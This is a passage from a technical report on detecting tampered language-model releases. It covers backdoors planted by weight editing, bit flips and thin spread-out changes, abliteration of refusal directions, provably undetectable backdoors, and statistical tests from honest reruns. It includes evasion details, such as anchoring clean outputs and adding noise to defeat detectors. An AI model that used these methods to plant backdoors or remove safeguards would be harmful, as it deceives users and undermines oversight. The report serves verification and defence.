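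*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a related method, a set of exact tests for whether a second model, or a text, is independent of a developer's model. The tests use a record of the order in which the developer's model saw its training examples, and look for traces of that order. A developer who doesn't want to disclose all its data can disclose part of the record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The tests require either a large amount of text from the second model or the retraining of several language models. They could help a verifier check a declared data order, but a publisher who trained in that order and then edited the weights would probably leave most of the trace intact.

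## Edits confined to a few weights or directions

An edit too small to affect the total distance between a release and a rerun can still leave a recognisable pattern in the weights. Several known methods change only a few matrices, a few directions within a matrix, or a few bits.

### Changing single facts

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one fact in a language model by altering one matrix in one layer. The matrix $W$ turns an internal vector $k$, which represents the subject of the fact, into an output $Wk$ that influences the answer. ROME finds an output $v$ that would produce the new answer. According to Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, it then adds the matrix

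$$\Delta = \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

where $C$ describes the vectors that the matrix usually receives and helps to limit the effect on other facts.

For example, let $W$ and $C$ both be the 2 by 2 identity matrix, with $k = (1, 2)$ and $v = (3, 1)$. The formula then gives a $\Delta$ with rows (0.4, 0.8) and (−0.2, −0.4). The edited matrix maps $k$ to $v$, and its output for (2, −1), which is perpendicular to $k$, does not change. Each row of $\Delta$ is a multiple of (1, 2), so $\Delta$ has rank one. In a full-sized matrix, such an edit changes nearly every weight, but two vectors are enough to describe it.

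Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 separate ROME edits to GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 99.9 per cent of cases, and in 96.3 per cent when they rephrased the question. On related facts about other subjects, the correct answer was more probable than the inserted one 75.8 per cent of the time. The other 24.2 per cent may include mistakes that the unedited model would also have made, so it does not measure damage from the edits alone.

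A few ROME edits broke the whole model. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that these edits were about 400 times as large as normal ones. *Rebuilding ROME* traced the problem to the original code, which used two different versions of $k$ in the formula. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports the damage as perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In one model, perplexity was 74 after normal edits and 26,085 after the worst of these edits. Using one version of $k$ throughout brought it down to 71. A verifier would notice the broken models at once, but wouldn't see this damage in models edited with the repaired method.

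MEMIT, a related method, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (2025), Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues used it to make 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, and the norms of the edited matrices grew to more than 10 times their original values. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) also finds that the squared norm grows exponentially under repeated editing. Thousands of edits are therefore easy to detect from the norms alone, but a single edit is not.

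### Backdoors planted by editing

In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) adapted this kind of editing to backdoors. They needed only 15 example texts and changed one matrix in each of three layers. In a film-review sentiment test, the trigger made both GPT2-XL and GPT-J give the attacker's chosen answer every time. Without the trigger, GPT2-XL's accuracy was 57.8 per cent before and after the edit, while GPT-J's was 64.2 per cent before and 64.3 per cent after.

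The edits also preserved unrelated abilities. GPT2-XL's score on a question-answering test went from 44.5 to 44.3. When Li and colleagues instead planted the backdoor by fine-tuning all the weights on the full training set, the score fell to 31.6. Even after the edited models were fine-tuned on clean data, the trigger still worked every time in GPT2-XL and 89 per cent of the time in GPT-J.

Each change has rank at most 30, because the update combines one vector for each of 30 texts, 15 with the trigger and 15 without it, and each vector can add at most one to the rank. The smaller dimension of the edited matrices is 1,600 in GPT2-XL and 4,096 in GPT-J, so the backdoor occupies a small fraction of the available directions.

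### Flipped bits

*BridgeHammer* (2026) cites an attack called OneFlip, which can install a backdoor in some models by changing one bit of one 32-bit weight. *PrisonBreak* (2024) reports that flipping 25 or fewer bits can make a language model comply with requests it would normally refuse. These papers study attackers who disturb the memory of a running computer, but a publisher could change the same bits in a model's file before releasing it.

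The effect of flipping a bit depends on which bit it is. For a weight of 0.02 in 32-bit format, flipping the last bit changes the value by about 0.000000002, flipping one of the exponent bits changes it to 0.32, and flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about $7 \times 10^{36}$. *ROBBIN* (2026) warns that a single accidental flip of this kind can ruin a model, so an attacker has to choose bits carefully for the attack to be useful.

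A change from 0.02 to 0.32 would raise the distance between GPU types described earlier from 1.1 to only about 1.14, which is within the ordinary variation.

### Removing a refusal direction

In many language models, refusing harmful requests depends on a direction in the internal activations, the numbers that pass between layers. Removing this direction from the weights, a practice known as abliteration, suppresses refusals. Hurtado (2026) notes in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* that abliterated versions appear within days of major open releases. The basic form removes the same direction from matrices in many layers, and the change to each matrix has rank one.

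Removing one output direction from a matrix with 4,096 of them would change the matrix by 1/64 of its norm, or 1.6 per cent, if each direction carried an equal share of the squared norm. A real refusal direction may carry more or less than an equal share.

| Edit | Weights changed | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|
| One fact (ROME, GPT-J) | 67 million, or 1.1%, in one matrix | 1 |
| 100 facts (MEMIT, Llama 3 8B) | 290 million, or 3.7%, in five matrices | At most 100 per matrix |
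| Backdoor (BadEdit, GPT2-XL) | 31 million, or 2.1%, in three matrices | At most 30 per matrix |
| Backdoor (BadEdit, GPT-J) | 200 million, or 3.3%, in three matrices | At most 30 per matrix |
| Flipped bits | 1 to 25 | At most the number of flips |
| Removed refusal direction | Most weights in the edited matrices | 1 per matrix |

### When a rank-one edit stands out from noise

Suppose a verifier subtracts one matrix of a rerun from the same matrix in the release. The singular value decomposition splits the difference $D$ into rank-one pieces:

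$$D = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ have length one, so the singular values $s_i$ give the sizes of the pieces, in descending order. The squares of the singular values add up to the squared L2 norm of $D$. A rank-one edit has all its norm in one piece, while random noise spreads its norm over thousands.

For an $m$ by $n$ matrix of independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the total norm is about $\sigma\sqrt{mn}$ but the largest singular value is only about $\sigma(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})$. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out what happens when someone adds a rank-one matrix to noise like this. In very large matrices, the largest singular value rises above the noise only if the norm of the added matrix exceeds

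$$\sigma\,(mn)^{1/4}$$

They state the result for an $n \times m$ matrix with noise of variance $1/m$, where the threshold is $(n/m)^{1/4}$. Multiplying this threshold by $\sigma\sqrt{m}$ gives the form above.

In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the noise has a total norm of 4,096σ and a largest singular value of 128σ. The threshold is 64σ, about 1.6 per cent of the noise's total norm. The formulas also give the largest singular value after the edit and how closely its direction matches the edit's. A match of 1 means the verifier recovers the edit's direction exactly.

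| Norm of the edit | Share of the noise norm | Largest singular value | Match with the edit's direction (squared cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32σ | 0.8% | 128σ | 0 |
| 64σ | 1.6% | 128σ | 0 |
| 96σ | 2.3% | 139σ | 0.56 |
| 128σ | 3.1% | 160σ | 0.75 |
| 256σ | 6.3% | 272σ | 0.94 |

An edit at the threshold would raise the total distance by only about 0.01 per cent, far too little for a test of total distance to detect. The singular values can also be compared within a single matrix, since the thousands of smaller ones show how large the noise is.

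Spreading an edit over more directions makes it harder to detect. If an edit has 30 equal pieces, each piece has to pass the threshold separately, so the edit is detectable only if its total norm exceeds $\sqrt{30} \times 64\sigma$, or about 350σ, which is 8.6 per cent of the noise norm. Backdoors spread over very many directions can therefore be much larger without being detected by this test.

Checking individual entries is a better test for a change to a single weight. Among 16.8 million entries of Gaussian noise, the largest is usually about 5.4σ in size, so a change of 7σ would stand out clearly even though it is less than 0.2 per cent of the noise norm.

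Full reruns are noisy enough to hide some of these edits. Chang and colleagues measured a relative distance of 1.34. At that distance, independent noise in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would put the detection threshold at 2.1 per cent of the weights' norm. Removing a refusal direction changes the matrix by roughly 1.6 per cent, too little to detect.

But abliteration removes the same direction in many layers, so a verifier can place the difference matrices side by side and test them as one. With 32 matrices, the edit's norm grows by a factor of $\sqrt{32}$, about 5.7, while the threshold grows by only $32^{1/4}$, about 2.4. The edit would then be about 1.8 times the threshold.

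### Why real noise is less favourable

The calculation is optimistic because differences between real runs are not independent across weights. Each gradient combines a matrix's inputs with the errors at its output. The inputs tend to share directions, so training moves many weights together. Two honest runs can therefore differ strongly along a few directions, and the largest singular values of their difference can be far above 128σ. If the difference between honest runs already has a singular value of 500σ, a value of 160σ is not evidence of an edit.

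Ordinary training does produce such directions. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, compared the weights of fine-tuned language models with those of their base models. The largest singular directions of the differences corresponded to behaviour learned in fine-tuning, including mathematical problem solving, emoji use, and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. These behaviours came from normal commercial and academic training, without any backdoor.

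Zhong and Raghunathan also studied models with known backdoors. They took the top 20 directions from each matrix and flagged inputs that activated any of them unusually strongly. Across nine set-ups, this caught 93 to 100 per cent of the inputs containing a trigger and falsely flagged fewer than 1 per cent of harmless inputs. In one model, the direction that cleanly identified the trigger was only the twelfth largest in its matrix, so a verifier who looked only at the largest would have missed it. The method needs an input that contains the trigger, so it works only while someone is using the model.

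They compared base models with fine-tuned ones, so their results do not show how much low-rank structure the difference between two honest reruns would have. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's general formula allows for other kinds of noise, since it calculates the threshold from the distribution of the noise's singular values. But it assumes that the edit's direction is unrelated to the noise, and a publisher might choose an edit along directions in which honest runs already differ. The 1.6 per cent figure is therefore better read as a favourable case than as a detection floor for real models.

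### Comparing with an original or a rerun

A verifier who holds a trusted copy of the original weights has a much easier task. Subtracting it from the release leaves only the edit, however small, and a hash detects even one changed bit. The difference can also reveal what the edit was for. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) points out that all the rows of a ROME update are multiples of one vector, which depends on the edited subject. The verifier can compare this vector with those of candidate subjects to find the closest match.

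When a release can only be compared with a rerun, the difference between them contains both the edit and the reproduction noise. One alternative avoids the noise by looking for traces of editing in the release alone. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried this with single-fact edits in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. They trained a detector on 600 edited copies of a model's weight matrix. Given a new edited matrix, it identified the inserted answer with 99 per cent accuracy in GPT2-XL and 91 per cent in the newer Qwen2.5.

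They also tried to undo edits by deleting the largest singular components of the edited matrix. In GPT2-XL, the largest component was almost parallel to the edit (a cosine similarity of 0.98), and deleting it restored the original answer in 87 per cent of cases. In Llama 3, the similarity was 0.20. Deleting the largest component restored 5 per cent of the original answers, and deleting the largest 15 restored 80 per cent. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) cautions that one component may contain information about several facts, so deleting it could also remove legitimate knowledge.

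The same deletions can help distinguish edited weights from unedited ones. Youssef and colleagues deleted between 0 and 15 components and counted how many different continuations the model gave for the same unrelated text. Edited GPT-J gave 2.46 on average, compared with 1.37 for unedited GPT-J. The gap was much smaller for Llama 3, which gave 1.84 when edited and 1.36 when unedited.

These traces may partly reflect crude editing. Youssef and colleagues attribute their detector's accuracy mainly to overfitting, which makes the inserted answer far too probable. In the work on 10,000 edits, a batched form of ROME gave inserted facts an average probability of 0.99 in Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.49 for facts learned in pretraining. Stopping the optimisation earlier lowered the average for inserted facts to 0.61. A detector that relies on excessively high probabilities may do worse on such edits.

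### An audit for removed refusals

Hurtado built an audit to find open models whose refusal behavior someone had removed. It compares each candidate with a trusted reference, normally the model the candidate was made from, and combines two signals.

The first is the activation gap. The auditor runs harmful and harmless prompts through the candidate and reference models and measures how far apart the two sets of activations are along the refusal direction in each model. The signal $\rho$ is the candidate's gap divided by the reference's. It is near 1 if the refusal mechanism is intact and falls towards 0 as an edit removes it.

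The second is the share of the weight difference that lies in its largest singular component:

$$E_1 = \frac{s_1^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

averaged over matrices in the middle layers. A pure rank-one edit has an $E_1$ of 1.

The audit puts both signals on a common scale and adds them, because each covers a weakness of the other. The activation gap can miss an edit that removes refusals along several directions at once. $E_1$ responds to any low-rank change, even one that doesn't remove refusals. In one check, a model trained to refuse more also had an $E_1$ of 1.

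Hurtado assembled a registry of 273 public checkpoints from the Qwen, DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Because computing power was limited, the main results cover only 94 of them: 57 uncensored models, which had lost their refusals, and 37 models with harmless edits. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen uncensored model scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 95 per cent of the time. The activation gap alone had an AUROC of 0.84, and the weight signal alone had 0.90.

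At the selected cut-off, the audit caught 53 of the 57 uncensored models and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37 harmless ones (14 per cent). The weight signal alone, with a cut-off of 0.5, flagged 22 per cent of the harmless models. When Hurtado set the combined cut-off on some families and tested it on another, it caught 90 per cent of the uncensored models and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the harmless ones. Because there were so few harmless models, the 95 per cent interval for the 11 per cent figure runs from 3 to 22 per cent. Hurtado recommends a manual review of flagged models, which is sensible at these error rates.

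The audit depends heavily on the reference. In one test, mistakenly using a related clean model as the reference lowered $E_1$ from 1.0 to 0.77, but the audit still flagged the candidate. If the declared reference has itself lost its refusals, however, both signals can look normal. Hurtado also showed that an owner who knows the audit can train a model to pass it while still giving unsafe answers to all 20 test prompts, though this experiment covered only one small model.

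A rerun would be a poor substitute for the reference. For independent noise in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $E_1$ is about 0.001. A rank-one edit would have to be about as large as the noise to raise $E_1$ to 0.5. The relative distance between full runs is 1.34, so such an edit would be larger than the original matrix. The activation gap might be less affected by the change of reference, but Hurtado did not measure how much it varies between unedited reruns.

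Hurtado proposes that the reference carry a hash signed by its publisher. This protects against someone who alters a model after its release, but not against a publisher who edits the model before signing it.

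## Backdoors spread thinly over many weights

A publisher can also plant a backdoor by slightly changing a large share of the weights. No single weight then looks unusual, and the total distance from the original can still be small.

### How tiny changes add up

A neuron multiplies each of its $n$ inputs $x_j$ by a weight and adds the products. If each weight changes by $\delta_j$, the sum changes by

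$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_j x_j$$

Suppose every input is 1 or −1 and every change has the same size $\varepsilon$. The trigger produces one particular pattern of signs in the inputs. If the publisher gives each change the sign of the matching input, every product is $+\varepsilon$ and the total is $n\varepsilon$. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the products cancel and the total is typically about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$:

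| Inputs n | Aligned changes | Random changes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 4,096 | 4.1 | 0.064 | 64 |
| 16,384 | 16.4 | 0.128 | 128 |

The L2 size of the change is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ whether the change is aligned or random, so L2 distance does not distinguish the two. With 4,096 inputs and weights of typical size 0.016, the neuron's ordinary output has a magnitude of about 1. An aligned change of about 6 per cent to each weight adds 4.1 to that output when the trigger is present.

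An ordinary input whose signs are unrelated to the trigger's changes the output by only about 0.064. The difference between the trigger's effect and that of ordinary inputs is smaller if those inputs resemble the trigger. An input that matches the trigger's signs in 55 per cent of positions, for example, would change the output by 0.41.

A change spread over many weights can still lie in a single direction. If an edit makes all 4,096 neurons in a layer respond to the same trigger pattern, the change to their weight matrix has rank one, and a verifier can look for it in the singular values. Under the idealised assumption that the noise is independent across weights with standard deviation σ, the edit becomes detectable when it changes each weight by about σ/64. At that size, the edit makes the trigger move each neuron by 64σ, about as much as the noise does. But the noise moves the neurons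 in random directions, while the publisher chooses the directions of the edit. If we ignore the function between the layers, a neuron in the next layer whose weights match the signs of the edit's movements receives about 64 times as much from the edit as from the noise. An edit at the limit of detection can therefore still have a large effect on the output.

### Backdoors with a limit on every weight

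In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested how small the weight changes that add a backdoor can be. They retrained finished classifiers to respond to a trigger while keeping every weight within a fixed distance of its original value. The trigger was one added word that made text classifiers choose the positive class, or a small black patch that made CIFAR-10 image classifiers choose the class "dog".

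The table gives the average change as a share of the average weight size, followed by the relative L2 distance.

| Model and task | Bound | Average change | Relative L2 | Trigger success | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, film reviews | 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.54% | 92.5% | 80.0%, 75.8% |
| Convolutional network, opinions | 0.01 | 0.12% | 0.47% | 100% | 88.2%, 86.6% |
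| LSTM network, film reviews | 0.01 | 2.99% | 2.34% | 99.2% | 80.8%, 77.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 5.96% | 4.20% | 90.6% | 91.5%, 87.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 9.19% | 6.88% | 99.8% | 91.5%, 89.8% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 7.54% | 5.65% | 99.9% | 93.3%, 92.0% |

Guessing would give a success rate of about 50 per cent on the text tasks and 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, so the backdoors clearly worked. They also lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 4 points, though looser bounds made the drop smaller. In the convolutional text network, the average change was much smaller than the relative L2 distance, so a minority of weights accounted for most of the change. In the ResNets, the change was more evenly spread.

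Garg and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that rounding could conceal such a backdoor when someone moves a model to other hardware or a smaller number format. Rounding a weight of 0.1 to BF16 moves it by at most 0.00024, far less than the bounds in the table. An 8-bit format with evenly spaced levels could move the ResNet-20 weights by up to about 0.009, which is comparable to those bounds. But rounding follows fixed rules, so a verifier who holds the original weights can round them in the same way and compare hashes.

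### Keeping clean behaviour the same

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, found that an explicit bound on the weight change is usually unnecessary, because fine-tuning a trained model to obey a trigger nearly always left it close to its starting weights. They then added logit anchoring, a penalty for changing the model's raw output scores (logits) on clean inputs, so that the backdoored model would match the original on individual inputs as well as in overall accuracy.

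In one experiment, the attacker had only 640 images with which to backdoor a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. Ordinary backdoor training lowered accuracy from 94.7 to 93.6 per cent, while anchoring kept it at 94.4 per cent with an attack success rate of 97.3 per cent. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.071 with ordinary backdoor training and 0.014 with anchoring.

Anchoring worked less well on text. With 64 sentences to train on, the trigger worked 99.9 per cent of the time in an anchored BERT model, but the model's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.6 to 84.9 per cent, a drop that a verifier would notice.

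The fine-tuned image backdoors were also harder to detect and remove than one trained from random initial weights. A test that measures a model's confidence on noisy images easily detected the backdoor trained from scratch but missed the fine-tuned ones. Further training on 2,000 clean images removed the backdoor trained from scratch but left the anchored one working. A stronger method, which also used a second clean model as a teacher, almost completely removed both.

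### Backdoor size and reproduction noise

Garg and colleagues did not measure how far apart two honest runs of their classifier end up. The closest comparison is from Jia and colleagues, who also trained ResNet-20 and found that full reruns ended about 68 apart in L2 distance. They did not divide this distance by the norm of the weights, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

Independently trained copies were 71.4 apart. If their weights had equal norms and unrelated directions, each norm was about 50. The ResNet-20 backdoors, which changed the weights by 4 to 7 per cent of the norm, would then correspond to distances of about 2 to 3.5. Adding the larger backdoor to the run-to-run difference would raise the distance by only about 0.1. These figures only indicate scale, because they rest on that assumption and the training recipes may also have differed.

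Zhang and colleagues report distances without dividing by the norm. Their ResNet-34 models backdoored by fine-tuning were mostly between 1 and 2.2 from the clean model, while a backdoored model trained from random initial weights was 44.1 away. The change made by a backdoor can therefore be a small fraction of the distance between separately trained models. The 44.1 does not measure reproduction noise, because that model was not an honest rerun with the same seed.

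### Recent results on language models

*Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) extends the evidence to language models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights. An inexpensive language model designed the backdoors itself, and the best succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time on the kind of text they were designed for. Some changed many weights in a matrix, yet altered its norm by as little as 0.29 to 0.54 per cent. Others altered a single neuron, which is 6,144 weights out of 1.24 billion.

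A check of a matrix's norm alone can miss a fairly large edit, because the norm can change by much less than the size of the edit. If an edit is perpendicular to the existing weights, then by Pythagoras' theorem an edit of about 8 per cent of the norm increases the norm by 0.29 per cent, and an edit of about 10 per cent increases it by 0.54 per cent.

Some of the damage didn't show up in overall accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Edits designed on Yelp reviews also had side effects of 8.75 to 10.5 percentage points that appeared only on a broader set of film reviews. The paper recommends verifying a model's origin with signed records and hashes instead of relying on its test scores.

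In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for traces of the trigger in the weights without running the model. In two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the method correctly named one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors, but for none of the 16 whose attacker had adapted to the method. In eight of those 16, the attacker had filled part of the model with random noise, and the trigger still worked every time.

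These results are not directly comparable with Chang and colleagues' noise measurements, which come from other language models and give distances over the whole model. But Khilar's result shows that extra noise can defeat a test that works on ordinary backdoors.

### What "undetectable" means

If one test fails to find a backdoor, a better test might still find it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether some backdoors can evade every practical test.

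The definition of an undetectable backdoor involves two training procedures. One trains a classifier honestly, and the other returns a backdoored classifier along with a secret key, which lets its holder change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm, given a model, can identify which procedure produced it noticeably more often than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

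In the black-box version of the definition, the tester can only send inputs and read answers. In the white-box version, the tester also sees all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for three constructions, each of which depends on an unproven but widely accepted assumption in cryptography or complexity theory:

| Construction | Models covered | Tester's access | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
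| Digital signatures | Any classifier | Black-box | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of cosine neurons | White-box | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| Random ReLU network | One hidden layer of ReLU neurons | White-box | Finding a planted clique (a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network) is hard on average |

The signature construction adds a circuit that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest. Without the secret key, no one can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. But Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the circuit from someone who reads the weights.

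The ReLU construction hides its secret in the random weights themselves. An honest procedure draws each neuron's weights from a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. The backdoored procedure uses a slightly larger spread along one secret direction $v$:

$$\text{honest: } \mathcal{N}(0, I) \qquad \text{backdoored: } \mathcal{N}(0, I + \theta\, v v^\top)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\theta$ sets the extra spread. The direction $v$ is sparse, meaning that only a few of its entries are nonzero. Anyone who knows $v$ can measure the spread along it. Without $v$, a tester faces a problem called sparse PCA. If 64 of 4,096 entries are nonzero, there are more than $10^{141}$ possible sets of positions. The proof that the problem is hard relies on the planted-clique assumption rather than on this count, since a clever method might avoid trying every set.

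Both white-box results apply to networks in which only the output layer is trained and the hidden layer keeps its random initial weights. Training a transformer normally changes the weights in every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can be made to survive gradient descent, and they do not establish whether a trained transformer can contain a white-box undetectable backdoor.

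### Attempts to cover trained networks

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extend the sparse PCA argument to trained image classifiers. They hide a sparse change under random noise added to the fully connected layers near the output. They prove that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can reliably distinguish the result from the same classifier with only the noise added.

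A verifier who accepts a certain amount of noise as honest faces a similar problem. If reproduction noise looked like the added noise, the proof would suggest that no efficient test on the weights could distinguish a clean release from a backdoored one, even with the original weights for comparison. But real reproduction noise affects the whole network and has its own structure, while Choudhary and colleagues add independent noise to selected parts of a few layers.

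Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. They argue that adding noise to weights after training gives a distribution that training would not naturally produce.

The proof also describes what happens as layers become very wide, and the experiments show a weakness at ordinary sizes. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 86.8 to 78.3 per cent, while adding only the noise left it at 86.8. A verifier could often tell those two models apart with a simple accuracy test. The vision transformer is a stronger example of a hidden backdoor, because its accuracy fell only from 97.5 to 97.3 per cent and the trigger succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time.

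Three existing detectors did poorly on these models. On average, the rates at which they flagged backdoored and clean models differed by only 12 percentage points.

Eggen and colleagues propose a backdoor that strengthens a direction the classifier has already learned. In a vision transformer trained on blood-cell images, their trigger succeeded 89 per cent of the time after the edit and never before it, while accuracy stayed at 99 per cent. In another test, where the trigger made the model classify cars as trucks, the edit raised the success rate only from 91 per cent in the clean model to 95 per cent. They conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable but do not prove it, and they assume that the tester has no clean model for comparison. A verifier who repeats the training has a clean model, although it differs from the released model by the reproduction noise.

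The theory is less complete for language models. Choudhary and colleagues cite a backdoor construction based on program obfuscation that covers language models but is impractical. Eggen and colleagues cite another that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. No efficient tester can find an input that activates this backdoor, but someone who reads the weights may still be able to detect its presence.

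Planting a backdoor only through training labels gives the attacker less protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that if a training procedure can teach a model a trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way either.

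Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the argument. For a simple secret rule, the attacker's and defender's success rose together, and for a cryptographically hard rule, both stayed at chance. However, the defender needs examples of inputs with and without the trigger, which a verifier usually doesn't have. The argument also does not cover direct weight edits or tampered random numbers, both of which a dishonest publisher can use.

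### Who chooses the random numbers

In the two white-box constructions, the publisher runs the declared algorithm on the declared data and tampers only with the random numbers. If the verifier reuses those numbers, an exact rerun reproduces the backdoor and passes even a hash comparison. No efficient test can distinguish the tampered numbers from properly sampled ones.

Requiring the publisher to use a short seed and a standard generator makes this much harder. A 64-bit seed can produce at most $2^{64}$ different lists of numbers, while a million 32-bit weights have $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible values, so a list prepared in advance will almost certainly not match any seed's output.

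The publisher could still search through many seeds. If a score the publisher cares about follows a bell curve across seeds, the best of a million seeds will typically score about 4.9 standard deviations above the average. Committing to a seed before training does not prevent this search, because the publisher can finish it before committing.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies: the verifier supplies the random numbers, the publisher proves that it drew them honestly, or several parties draw them together. A joint public draw could work as follows:

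1. The publisher fixes the code, data and settings, and publishes a hash of them.
2. Each party chooses a random number in secret and publishes a hash of it.
3. The parties reveal their numbers, and anyone can check them against the hashes.
4. A fixed rule combines the numbers into the seed.

If at least one party chooses honestly and everyone reveals their number, no other party can steer the result. The rules must also cover a party that sees the other numbers and then refuses to reveal its own. The draw must come after the publisher fixes the recipe, because a publisher who already knew the seed could adjust the data or settings to suit it.

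The verifier can then generate the initial weights from the public seed and use a hash to check that they match the publisher's exactly. Chang and colleagues confirmed such a match before their reruns.

A public seed does not reveal edits made during or after training. Unless training repeats exactly, a publisher can also train several times from the same public seed, get a different model each time, and release whichever it prefers. The released model's training run would involve no tampering, so the verifier would also need a record of every run the publisher started.

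## Setting a tolerance from honest reruns

A verifier who cannot repeat a run exactly has to decide how much difference to accept. The most direct way to set this tolerance is to train the model honestly several times and measure how much the results vary.

### Building the test

Statisticians call the spread of a measure across honest runs its null distribution. Building a test from it takes five steps:

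1. Choose the statistic, such as L2 distance or prediction churn, before looking at the release.
2. Train honest reruns, varying everything that the publisher could honestly have done differently.
3. Compute the statistic for each rerun. These values estimate the null distribution.
4. Choose a false-alarm rate, say 1 per cent, and set δ at the value that only 1 per cent of honest models exceed.
5. Plant edits of known sizes in further honest reruns, and count how many of the edited models pass.

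The last step gives the detection floor, the smallest edit that the test catches reliably. This step needs a fair number of reruns that were not used to set δ. Even if a test catches 30 out of 30 planted edits, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent interval).

The verifier should choose the statistic in advance because every extra statistic adds another chance of a false alarm. If the verifier checks ten independent statistics, each with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, an honest publisher fails at least one of them 9.6 per cent of the time. Lowering each rate to 0.1 per cent brings the overall rate down to about 1 per cent but requires many more reruns.

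### How many reruns the test needs

The simplest test ranks the release among the reruns. For each of the $n+1$ models, the verifier computes a score $T$, such as its average distance from the other $n$. If $T_0$ is the release's score, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\, i : T_i \ge T_0 \,\}}{1 + n}$$

where the count covers the reruns that score at least as high as the release. *Score-based Generative Modeling for Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) uses this formula with computer-generated copies in place of reruns. It proves that the p-value falls to α or below with a probability of at most α, provided the scores are exchangeable. Here that means that only chance distinguishes the release from the reruns, so that an honest release is equally likely to take any rank.

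Suppose four reruns score 1.31, 1.32, 1.33 and 1.34, and the release scores 1.36. No rerun scores as high as the release, so $p = 1/5$, or 20 per cent. A release score of 50 would give the same p-value, because the p-value depends only on how many reruns score at least as high as the release. With $n$ reruns, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. The smallest p-value with the 25 MultiBERTs is therefore 3.8 per cent, and a verifier who wants 1 per cent needs 99 reruns.

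Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) reached the same limit in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They tested ten comparisons with 20,000 random shuffles of their data each, and all ten p-values were 1/20,001 (about 0.00005), the lowest value possible with that many shuffles. Shuffling data 20,000 times takes little compute, but pretraining a large model even 99 times for one check would take too much.

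A verifier needs fewer reruns if it assumes that honest scores follow a normal distribution. It can then set the tolerance at the average honest score plus some number of standard deviations, using a larger number when it has fewer runs to estimate from.

| Honest reruns | Smallest p-value from ranks | Bell-curve tolerance for 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | Mean + 4.1 standard deviations |
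| 10 | 9.1% | Mean + 3.0 |
| 25 | 3.8% | Mean + 2.5 |
| 99 | 1.0% | Mean + 2.4 |

The bell-curve column is reliable only if honest runs follow a bell curve, and five runs are too few to show whether one honest run in a hundred goes badly wrong. In PolyPythias, two of the ten largest models went badly wrong.

Exchangeability can fail too, and more reruns can then make a false accusation look stronger. In the smaller-model comparison by Chang and colleagues, the released model was trained on a different type of GPU from the reruns, and it was slightly further from one rerun than the two reruns were from each other. If that gap is typical, a verifier who trains 99 reruns on one type of GPU could find the honest release further out than all of them and report a p-value of 1 per cent against an innocent publisher. The reruns should use the publisher's hardware and software, or else several kinds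 of each.

### The smallest detectable edit in a billion weights

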